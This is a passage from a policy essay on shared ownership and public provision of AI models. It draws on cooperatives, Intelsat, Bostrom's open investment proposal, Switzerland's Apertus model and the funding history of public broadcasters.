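An inspectorate would not help the people who lost access to Fable 5, because certifying a model as safe doesn't give anyone the right to use it. The IAEA has partly solved the equivalent problem for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Member countries that accept the agency's inspections can buy from it if a political dispute or other exceptional event interrupts their supply. An AI version might keep a recent model and some computers in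 reserve for hospitals and other essential services if their governments agreed to inspections. Unlike uranium, which keeps almost indefinitely, the model would need regular replacement.

A public laboratory could also help train an AI agency's inspectors. The American laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, has trained the IAEA's inspectors since 1980, because people who have worked with nuclear material know how someone might hide it. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for the companies that an AI agency would have to inspect. A public laboratory could give inspectors experience of training models, even if its own models stayed some way behind the companies' models.

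## Ownership by members: Intelsat, cooperatives and wide shareholding

CERN's member governments pay for it out of taxes, and each has one vote regardless of how much it contributes. An AI laboratory could instead belong to its users, who would invest in it, pay for what they used and vote on how to run it.

A cooperative is a business owned by its users, suppliers or workers. Usually each member has one vote, and the business returns any surplus to members in proportion to how much they buy from it or sell to it. Shareholders in an ordinary company vote and receive profits according to how many shares they hold, whether or not they use its products. Customers of a state-owned company can influence it only as voters. A users' cooperative that ran an AI model would be a commons by the test of who may change the rules, provided its members controlled it in practice.

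### When customers do better as owners

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explains in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) why most businesses belong to investors but some belong to their customers. Any of the groups a business deals with could own it, and Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to a group that keeps two kinds of cost low overall. The first is the cost to outsiders of dealing with a business they do not control, which is high when the business has a monopoly or when they cannot easily switch to another. *The ownership of firms* (2018) explains that customers in these cases can avoid exploitation by taking the business over. The second is the cost to owners of bearing the business's risks, supervising its managers and agreeing on what it should do.

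Agreement is much easier among people who want the same thing. Thompson recounts in *All firms are co-operatives?* that Hansmann calls an ordinary company a kind of cooperative. Its members are investors, who nearly all want a higher return. The economists Abrardi, Colombo and Mori point out that customers typically differ more from one another, so they find joint decisions harder.

Rural electricity in the United States fits the theory well. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had power, because private companies saw little profit in long lines with few customers. The federal government began offering low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, and within two decades about nine farms in ten were connected. The members had no other supplier and all wanted cheap, reliable power. When Hansmann wrote a book on the subject in 1996, consumer-owned utilities served one in eight American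 households, according to the website For Work / Against Work. But most members take little interest in running them, and turnout in board elections is often below 10%.

SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is also a cooperative. In the early 1970s a large New York bank was pressing its foreign partners to adopt its own messaging standard, which would have tied them to a competitor. Instead, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT in Belgium in 1973. It now connects more than 11,000 institutions and regularly adjusts its members' shareholdings to match how much they use it.

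Ownership by members has not protected SWIFT from government pressure. The European Union made it disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022. In November 2018, SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks again after the United States threatened it with sanctions, although the EU opposed the American policy.

### Would AI users make good owners?

Users of frontier AI have some reason to fear exploitation, especially if they have built their work around one company's model. But several companies compete for their business, and they can rent an open-weight model from many hosts, so they have much less reason for a takeover than American farmers had.

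AI users also want very different things. A hospital might use extra computing power to get more accurate answers, while a game studio would prefer faster ones. A security firm wants a model that will examine malicious code, but a school would prefer one that refuses. If they all owned one model, they would have to settle these disputes by vote, whereas customers of competing companies can each choose the model that suits them. Users would probably agree on privacy and reliable access, but they could get much of both through contracts.

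A cooperative makes more sense for a group whose members share unusual needs. READ-COOP, founded in Innsbruck in 2019, runs Transkribus, a service that uses AI to read old handwriting. Universities and archives developed Transkribus with EU research grants, including one of about €8 million, and set up the cooperative to keep it running after the grants ended. More than 200 institutions and individuals now own it. Members can train models on pages they have transcribed and share the results, which is useful because few companies would build a model for the handwriting of a particular seventeenth-century court.

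The philosopher Heath argues in *Are cooperatives more virtuous than corporations?* that cooperatives are good for their owners but bring few extra benefits to anyone else. READ-COOP does sell its service to non-members, but a cooperative of large banks that trained a fraud-detection model would have no commercial reason to share it with smaller competitors.

### The price of the frontier

Transkribus's models are tiny by frontier standards. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. Leading companies have spent far more since. To raise $40 billion, ten million users would each have to invest $4,000, and they might wait years for a return.

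Investors can bear such a risk more easily, because they can spread their money over many companies and sell their shares when they like. Members of a cooperative usually can't sell their stake at a profit. A cooperative could raise money from outside investors by giving them votes, but its users would then start to lose control. Borrowing is also difficult, because lenders want security and AI chips last only about four years, whereas a power line can serve a farm for decades. The electricity cooperatives did not solve the problem on their own, because they relied on cheap government loans.

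Running an existing model is much cheaper. If 20,000 members each paid $20 a month, a cooperative would have $4.8 million a year. At an assumed but realistic rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 270 chips running all year, enough for several copies of even the largest open-weight models. The members could choose their own privacy rules and safeguards, but they would still depend on someone else to train the next model and publish its weights.

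### What Intelsat's members paid and received

Governments can raise far more money than most groups of users, and in 1964 they raised it for communications satellites. The United States led the world in the technology and could have built a network alone. The telephone company AT&T planned one that would mainly have served rich countries, but the American government wanted a global system to win support in its contest with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build one with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

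The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), sets out the members' rights and obligations. Together, the members expected to invest $200 million, roughly $2 billion in today's money, and they owned the satellites in proportion to their investments. Most acted through their state telephone companies. Members paid for the capacity they used at a rate that covered running costs, depreciation and a return on capital, and they shared that return in proportion to their investments.

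Members could also use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, though only for Intelsat's own system. The treaty excluded satellite launch technology, since the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads, so the members could share a useful technology while the United States kept the most dangerous part. Separating the two would be much harder with a frontier model, whose useful and dangerous abilities are in the same weights.

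### Who could pass or block a decision

Each Intelsat member's votes matched its share of the investment, and the founders based these shares on expected telephone traffic. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0%. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% in total, reducing every founder's share proportionally. The American share could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6% (Forethought says 50.5%). If it had started at 60.1%, it could have dropped just below half.

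The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone if enough other members attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of major decision needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, large contracts and launches, the share needed from other members fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days.

| Voting with the United States | Their combined points | Enough for a major decision? | Enough where the 60-day rule applied? |
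|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The other members together had only 39 points, so they could not pass anything against the United States. The European members had 30.5 of these points and could block a major decision if they stayed united, because the United States could then get only 8.5 points from the remaining members. But if Italy and Switzerland, which together had 4.2 points, had voted with the United States, the decision would have passed. After 60 days, even a united Europe needed help from Canada, Australia or Japan to keep blocking a budget.

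These rules gave the allies some bargaining power but never let them take the lead. Their power could weaken as Intelsat grew. If newcomers had taken up their full 17%, they and the United States could have passed a major decision without the other founders. Forethought reports that in practice members made most decisions unanimously.

### Renegotiation and privatisation

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the treaty promised negotiations on a permanent agreement. Those talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. Comsat, which had both managed the satellites and represented the United States, lost its management role by 1979.

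The new treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), tied each member's investment to its actual use, which reduced a conflict over charges. Suppose the charges brought in $100 million more than it cost to run the satellites. A member with 10% of the use but 5% of the investment would pay $10 million of that surplus and get only $5 million back, so it would want lower charges. If it also had 10% of the investment, it would get the full $10 million back and have little reason to care how high the charges were. An AI consortium could adjust its members' investments in the same way, although their use of a model might change much faster than telephone traffic.

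No member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. This ended the American veto. On a board of 20, a country with 40% of the votes could normally block a decision, but not if 17 other governors supported it.

Intelsat's members had protected it from most competition. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005), by JayEtta Hecker of the audit office GAO, describes how this protection ended. Satellites became cheap enough for private companies, and in 1984 President Reagan declared that competition was in the national interest. PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took more of the business. Competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was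 immune from lawsuits. In many countries, the regulator that decided whether to admit competitors was also a part-owner of Intelsat.

Some members also wanted to privatise Intelsat, because they found decisions among governments too slow. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* reported that many also thought their duty to offer everyone the same prices made it hard to compete. When Intelsat cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries as well. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* found that most members from developing countries feared losing basic services if Intelsat changed. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company based in Bermuda, and the members received shares in it. By early 2005 four private investors had bought the company. A small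 intergovernmental body remained to check that the company met its public-service obligations.

Intelsat did what its founders wanted for about two decades, but it had a near-monopoly for most of that time. An AI consortium would have to compete from its first day with richer companies and free open-weight models.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill has proposed removing that competition. The treaty he outlines in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would create a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project unless the project permitted it. Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would do the work under contract. MacAskill calls the plan tentative and expects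 many details to be wrong.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that complied with the limits on training. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments and to companies, which would share in the profits but have no votes.

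Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing the values it was trained to follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement is essential because the United States could hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. Before the project sold the last 23% of shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 percentage points issued, or 67.5%, unless unsold shares counted in the total. It would also have a two-thirds majority if companies later bought all the remaining shares. Yet the draft treaty text at the end of the proposal mentions only the two-thirds of votes, which could leave the allies with less power than they had in Intelsat's first years.

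The plan includes other measures to limit American power. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect a stored copy. But a computer needs usable weights to run a model, so once six founders had approved its use, the country hosting the computers might find a way to copy them.

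Critics of an Intelsat for AI argue that so many partners would struggle to keep the technology from spreading. Supporters reply that the project could limit its membership, demand strong security from its contractors and share less technical information than Intelsat did. Countries with a stake in it would also have less reason to build or publish their own frontier models. This last argument is plausible for close allies with a large enough share, but less convincing for China or France, which could join only as junior members under rules the founders had written.

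The United States would also have to support the plan. In 1964 it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their land, and it had no successful satellite companies to bring under international control. Its allies have more to bargain with today, because it depends on Dutch and Taiwanese technology for its chips, but they would be asking it to restrict some of its most valuable companies.

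### Training with divided weights

Members might not need to trust anyone with a complete model if each held only part of it, even during training. A language model does its calculations in a series of layers, each with its own weights. One member's computers can run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers to the next member, who runs the following layers. During training, the corrections travel back along the same chain, and each member adjusts only its own weights.

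In 2022 researchers connected with BigScience demonstrated Petals, a system in which volunteers ran the 176-billion-weight BLOOM model over the internet, with each computer holding a few layers. It produced about one token a second. BLOOM's weights were already public, so Petals could divide the work among volunteers without needing to keep the weights secret.

Training this way is harder because the computers must exchange far more data. In 2025 the company Pluralis reported training models with up to 8 billion weights over the internet without giving any participant the whole model. It compressed the messages between computers up to a hundredfold, which made some training possible on connections of only 80 megabits a second. The largest open-weight model that Chinese laboratories released between January and July 2026 had about 350 times as many weights. Nobody has publicly shown that the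 method works at that scale with participants who distrust each other.

Dividing the weights would not make theft impossible. An open project needs several computers to hold each part in case one drops out, so a thief could join under many names and collect all the parts. A consortium of nine known governments could prevent that more easily, but its members could still distil the finished model by training another model on its answers, or a few of them could combine their parts. If only one country held a particular layer, it could stop the model for everyone by switching off its computers. Keeping spare copies of each layer in other countries would prevent this but make the whole model easier to assemble.

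### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving companies in charge and letting more people own them. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. This would be much quicker to arrange than a treaty because it uses existing company law and needs no public money. Bostrom also hopes that powerful foreigners who own part of a company will be less inclined to race against it or sabotage it.

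Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to show that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would score 0.96, because only 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. His plan scores lower, but both figures are close to complete inequality. Someone who invested $1,000 in a company worth $1 trillion would own a billionth of it, and many people could not afford that much.

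Votes could be even more concentrated than shares. In one version of the plan, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If the public held a million ordinary shares, the owners of 1,001 founders' shares could outvote them. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely too. But he also suggests special shares to let founders keep control, which they would presumably want before agreeing to sell.

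A company's shareholders also gain when its customers pay more, whereas a cooperative has little reason to overcharge its members, because they would get the surplus back. Governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of poor people, as Bostrom suggests, and use the dividends to pay for their access.

Shares in Anthropic would not have restored anyone's access to Fable 5 in June 2026, and foreign shareholders might also have lost money. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and perhaps letting a group of foreign governments jointly switch off the American ones if the United States broke its promises. That threat might deter an American government from seizing the company, but carrying it out would leave even more people without the model. A hospital in France would get more protection from a contract that let a French data centre keep running the model whatever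 the US government did.

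## A public option and the record of public broadcasting

A government that bought AI shares for its poorer citizens could pass on the dividends, but the companies would still decide who may use their models. The government could instead offer a model itself as a public option, meaning a public service open to everyone alongside private ones. Public libraries, for example, exist alongside bookshops. In *The Public Option* (2019), the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott add that the price must be reasonably affordable. Nobody has to use the public service, and private companies can still offer something better.

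A public option is a commons only if its users or the public have a say in its rules. Most public libraries don't meet that condition, because a council and its staff make the rules for borrowing. The programmers and officials who run today's public AI programmes also mostly make the rules themselves. A public AI service could give its users more control, for instance by letting them elect part of its board.

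### Apertus, the Swiss public model

Switzerland has come closest to offering a public option for AI. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, traces the Swiss model, Apertus, to the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Researchers at two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, wanted to know whether such a machine could train a large language model. With the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), they released Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

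The team followed stricter data rules than most developers. As Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues explain in *Apertus* (2025), the team used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages. It applied the refusals in place in January 2025 even to text that others had collected years earlier. The team also filtered out personal information. To keep the model from reciting its training text, it used a method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions so that the model isn't trained to reproduce whole passages. This strongly suppressed recitation, even of passages repeated 128 times in training. About 40% of the training text was non-English, covering over 1,800 languages.

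Apertus is useful but well behind the frontier. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads in its first year and at least 70 known deployments. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was getting six million downloads a month in 2025. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, some too sensitive to send to a commercial service. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not yet used it for any client because its answers strayed too often from the sources it was given. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes the model and uses it extensively, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

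A shortage of computing power does not explain that gap. Training the larger Apertus took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 40% more than Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which came out earlier the same year and is far stronger at programming and mathematics. Alibaba's model needs less computation per token because it uses only 22 billion of its weights for each one, while Apertus uses all 70 billion. The Swiss team's data rules also limited Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a fully open model has to do without some data and is weaker as a result.

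The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It can take in images and audio, reason before answering and handle texts four times as long as before. A new model, Apertus 2.0, should follow in 2027. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement by ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026).

People without a suitable computer can also use Apertus as a hosted service. CSCS offers one to Swiss academics. Public AI, the non-profit network that published *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), runs another for anyone in the world, including a version that needs no login. These services make Apertus a modest public option in practice.

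Apertus is harder to call a commons. The researchers decide what goes into each version and which values the model should follow, though they publish both. Users can send comments, and users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can choose to share their feedback with the team, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), but none of this gives them a vote. However, unhappy users are freer to leave than users of most open-weight models, because the published data and code would let them train a successor if they could get the chips.

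People can ask the Apertus team to remove their personal data, and the team responds by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. The Swiss AI Initiative's model page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, strongly advises users to download the new version every six months, but they don't have to.

### Current AI and public supercomputers

Current AI, a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, wants to build a "public option" that anyone can use for free. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that France gave the first €100 million, and that the other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Together they have committed over $400 million, and Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, stresses that the backers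 expect no financial return. But two of them sell AI themselves, and the public has no formal way to make any of them keep funding it.

Even $2.5 billion would come to only $500 million a year. OpenAI has committed about 100 times that, or about $50 billion, to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. With $500 million a year, Current AI could pay for datasets in neglected languages or for hosting models that others have trained, but it could hardly train frontier models of its own.

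Several governments provide computing power instead of a finished model. The largest machine in EuroHPC, the EU's joint programme, is JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 GH200 chips. Researchers and companies apply for time on it. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, but the pilot started with far less. These machines help people who know how to train or study models, but a teacher who wants help with a worksheet needs someone to run a service on them.

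CalCompute, California's public computing cluster, is still a plan, and the state has yet to find money for it. A state law of September 2025 created a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027. Its seats are for academics, AI experts, trade unions, and groups such as consumer advocates. That gives some of the people affected a part in drafting the rules, which neither EuroHPC nor the American pilot does.

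### Why open models might need public money

Tan and colleagues argue that open models will not give most people lasting access to AI unless public institutions support those models. They want public money to fund a model throughout its life, including further training and inference, and publicly accountable institutions to host and maintain it. Companies now do most of this work and can stop whenever it no longer suits them.

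The survey behind Mozilla's report supports the point about upkeep. When asked what made open models difficult to use, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% the complexity of running a model. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. A reliable public host would be more useful to many of these developers than another model.

Tan and colleagues answer the objection that the market already provides cheap or free AI by arguing that "access is not governance", because a company can withdraw its service. They tell those who would rather regulate companies that regulation can stop harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee anyone a usable service. They concede that public projects can be slow, wasteful and open to capture by special interests, but point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. Those examples are only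 partly reassuring, because when governments built them, no private company was offering a better version that improved every few months.

The argument works better as a case for insurance than as a prediction. Since Tan and colleagues published it in 2025, companies have continued to release strong open-weight models without public money, so a collapse in supply is not inevitable. But DeepSeek's new release policy suggests that the supply of the most capable open models could shrink. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that public hosting would also subsidise companies such as Meta, since cheap inference makes products built on these companies' models more profitable. A government could reasonably ask for something in return, such as the permanent right to host a model.

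### How long would a public machine need?

Training a strong model takes less computing than many people assumed. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that, because Kaplan wrote "most", Fable and Mythos could have taken more. So 10²⁶ operations is a sensible target for a model near the frontier, though perhaps not for the very best one.

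Suppose a public machine has 10,000 GH200 chips. Each can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format developers usually use for training. Chips spend some time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this maximum.

- Speed of the machine: 10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- Time for the run: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 25.3 million seconds, or about 293 days.

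Judging by the Apertus run, 40% seems generous. The run took about 6 million chip-hours, which works out at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 32% of the maximum. That figure excludes time lost to failures and other interruptions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which would lower the rate to 21%. The table applies all three rates to the example and to three real machines, including Britain's Isambard-AI.

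| Machine | GH200 chips | Days at 40% | Days at 32% | Days at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 537 | 681 | 1,004 |
| The example | 10,000 | 293 | 371 | 547 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 272 | 345 | 509 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 122 | 155 | 228 |

These times assume that nobody else uses the machine, but other scientists need it too, and the Apertus run never had more than 4,096 of Alps's chips. With that many chips running at the lowest rate, 10²⁶ operations would take over three and a half years. Ibrahim reports that people already dispute how much public computing time Apertus should get.

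The final training run also uses only a small part of the computing needed to develop a model. Developers first test ideas at smaller scales, produce artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A public laboratory that divided its chip time in the same way would need the whole machine for between three and a half and eight years to develop a model with a 293-day final run. Laboratories that follow others can skip some experiments, which may explain MiniMax's higher share, but three companies are too few to tell.

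A public laboratory with weaker training methods could also use 10²⁶ operations and get a worse model than a more efficient developer would, as the comparison between Apertus and Qwen suggests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A public model also requires spending on people and data. The Apertus report lists about 100 contributors and advisers, nearly all at universities and public research centres. *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* (Ibrahim, 2025) puts public funding for the wider Swiss AI Initiative at CHF 20 million until 2028, not counting its computing time on Alps. A leading AI company could spend that much on a handful of researchers.

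Finally, chips being used to train the next model cannot also be used to answer the public's questions. But running a model with older abilities is quickly getting cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. A government could therefore afford to offer everyone a decent model long before it could afford to train the best one.

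### Fees, taxes and yearly grants

Public broadcasters have operated alongside private ones for decades, so their history shows how a public option fares over time. British households have paid a licence fee for broadcasting since 1922, and the BBC has had a commercial television competitor since 1955. Governments have funded such broadcasters in three main ways.

| Source of money | Example | Who sets the amount | Main weakness |
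|---|---|---|---|
| Household fee | Germany, €18.36 a month | State parliaments, on the advice of an independent commission | Rich and poor households mostly pay the same |
| Earmarked tax | Finland, a capped share of personal income | Parliament | Parliament can lower it like any other tax |
| Grant from the budget | Canada, about C$1.4 billion a year | Parliament, every year | The broadcaster competes with hospitals and schools |

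A grant is the easiest form of funding to cut. On the eve of Australia's 2013 election, the opposition leader Tony Abbott promised no cuts to the public broadcaster, the ABC. The next year his government announced cuts of A$254 million over five years.

Fees are more stable, but politicians can still interfere with them. In 2020 the German state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase that the independent commission had recommended and the other 15 states supported. The Federal Constitutional Court overruled the state the following year, because the constitution entitles public broadcasters to enough money to do their job. Britain has no such ruling, and its government froze the BBC's fee for two years from 2022, while inflation rose above 10%.

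A fee also needs public support. In 2018 Swiss campaigners forced a national vote on abolishing the country's broadcasting fee, and 71.6% of voters chose to keep it. The vote made Swiss broadcasting more like a commons than most public services are, judged by who may change the rules, because the people who paid the fee decided whether it would continue.

### Keeping governments out and letting the public in

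A well-funded public broadcaster can still come under government control. After Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it let a government minister choose the head of public television. The broadcaster became openly partisan while receiving large public subsidies. When the party lost power in 2023, the new government dismissed the managers and put the company into liquidation, using methods that some lawyers thought unlawful. Each side could cite the other's takeover to justify its own.

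Germany has stronger protection against government control. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a television channel under federal control. In 2014 it ruled that politicians and officials could hold at most a third of the seats on the council that supervises ZDF, a national broadcaster. Churches, unions, sports associations and other groups fill most of the rest. Viewers don't elect these members, and groups without a seat have little influence, but a government cannot simply appoint a majority.

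Dutch viewers have a more direct role. For about a century, associations of listeners and viewers have made many of the programmes on Dutch public channels. A new association that wanted a place in the system from 2022 needed 50,000 paying members. The membership rule lets minorities get on the air without persuading a majority, but it can also admit groups with low standards. One of the associations that joined in 2022, Ongehoord Nederland, was soon fined for breaking the public broadcasters' code of journalism.

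Pacifica, a small American radio network, went further after a dispute between its management and its stations. From the early 2000s, listeners who donated money or time elected most members of the stations' boards. The elections were expensive, few listeners voted, and factions fought over the boards while the network went into debt. Pacifica had other problems, including ruinously high rent for a transmitter on the Empire State Building. Even so, its record suggests that a public AI service should let users choose some of the people who oversee it, but leave daily management to professionals.

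### Public knowledge and democratic health

Countries with well-funded public broadcasters tend to have healthier democracies. In *Funding Democracy* (2021), Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard compared 33 countries, where public media funding ranged from about $3 per person a year in the United States to $142 in Germany. They found that countries with secure funding and strong legal protection for public media tended to score higher on an index of democracy.

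It is hard to tell which causes which. Rich, stable democracies can more easily afford good broadcasters, and their governments are less likely to take them over. People who already follow politics may also prefer public news. Stuart Soroka and colleagues tried to address this second problem in *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013) by using surveys from six countries to compare viewers of public news with otherwise similar viewers of commercial news. On average, the viewers of public news knew more about current affairs. The advantage varied across countries with the broadcaster's legal independence, share of public funding and audience size. But such a comparison can easily miss differences in curiosity between people of the same age and education.

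Better evidence on cause comes from differences in when and how well areas received particular channels. When the educational programme *Sesame Street* began on American non-commercial stations in 1969, about a third of the population could not receive it well, partly because many of the stations used frequencies that older sets picked up badly. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2019) found that children who grew up with good reception were more likely to be in the right school year for their age. The effect on their later careers was unclear. In Italy, Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) studied areas that happened to receive Silvio Berlusconi's commercial entertainment channels early. Children there grew up to be less interested in politics and did worse on tests of reasoning.

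Together, the two studies make it more plausible that television content changes people, and therefore that a public service with different aims from a commercial one could do some good. Neither study shows that a public broadcaster strengthens a democracy, and the evidence is too indirect to conclude that a public chatbot would do good, particularly if few people used it.

### Do public services crowd out private ones?

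Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard (2020) found little or no sign across the EU that free public broadcasting harms commercial broadcasters and newspapers, which often complain that they cannot compete with it. Countries with strong public broadcasters did not generally have weaker commercial television, and people there were not clearly less willing to pay for online news. This is another comparison between countries, so wealth could be hiding some damage, because rich countries can support both public and commercial media.

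Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel (1999) found more displacement in American radio. They compared local markets and concluded that public stations crowded out commercial ones in large cities, mostly for classical music and to a lesser extent for jazz. In small markets, public stations added classical music that no company would have broadcast. The results suggest that displacement depends on whether the public service copies what others would offer.

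A public AI service would probably do least harm to competitors in areas such as services in Romansh, a Swiss language with tens of thousands of speakers. A free general chatbot could take customers from private companies, and small firms that host open-weight models might suffer first. OpenAI could withstand losing some users to a public service two years behind its own. A government could avoid much of this harm by paying competing hosts to run the public model, but it would then depend on them.

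### Washington in 2025 and the BBC's charter

The end of American federal funding for public broadcasting shows how quickly a public option can lose its money. In 1967 a commission financed by the Carnegie Corporation recommended a tax on new television sets, paid into a trust fund, to protect public broadcasting from annual budget politics. Congress rejected the tax and created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal grants to local stations. Congress later tried to protect the grants by approving them two years in advance.

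Congress could still override that protection, and in July 2025 it took back about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. President Trump and his allies accused the broadcasters of political bias. The corporation began closing within weeks, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. The large national networks could continue because they received most of their money from stations, donors and sponsors. Small rural stations were far more exposed. KYUK in Bethel, Alaska, for example, had depended on the corporation for about 70% of its budget.

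The BBC is safer but has to renegotiate its terms about once a decade. Its current royal charter expires at the end of 2027. In December 2025 the British government published options for the next one, including reform of the licence fee and more income from advertising or subscriptions. Fewer people watch live television, and about one in eight households that should have bought a licence in 2024–25 did not. Advertising would bring in money but make the BBC compete directly with commercial channels, while subscriptions would exclude people who did not pay. A charter with no end date would at least spare the BBC from bargaining over its existence with whichever party was in power.

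### What carries over to AI

A public AI service could copy the better funding arrangements used for public broadcasting. About 40 million German households pay for broadcasting. An extra €1 a month from each would raise €480 million a year, enough to rent about 240 million chip-hours at €2 each. At the rate Apertus achieved when training ran without interruptions, a final training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 89 million chip-hours. If the final run used between 9.6% and 22.6% of the total computing time, developing the model would take between 390 million and 930 million chip-hours.

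So a fee of roughly €1.60 to €3.90 a month would pay for the computing to develop one such model a year. It would not cover staff, data or inference, and it would have to rise if frontier models needed much larger training runs. Still, it is small compared with the €18.36 a month that German households already pay for public broadcasting. Public funding is less of an obstacle than public teams' poor record so far at turning computing power into a strong model.

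A budget cut would hurt a public AI service that depended on a yearly grant more than it would hurt a broadcaster. A broadcaster that loses half its budget can make fewer programmes or repeat old ones, but an AI laboratory may have to abandon a training run, and users soon outgrow its existing model. It would make sense to fix the funding for at least two or three generations of models at a time.

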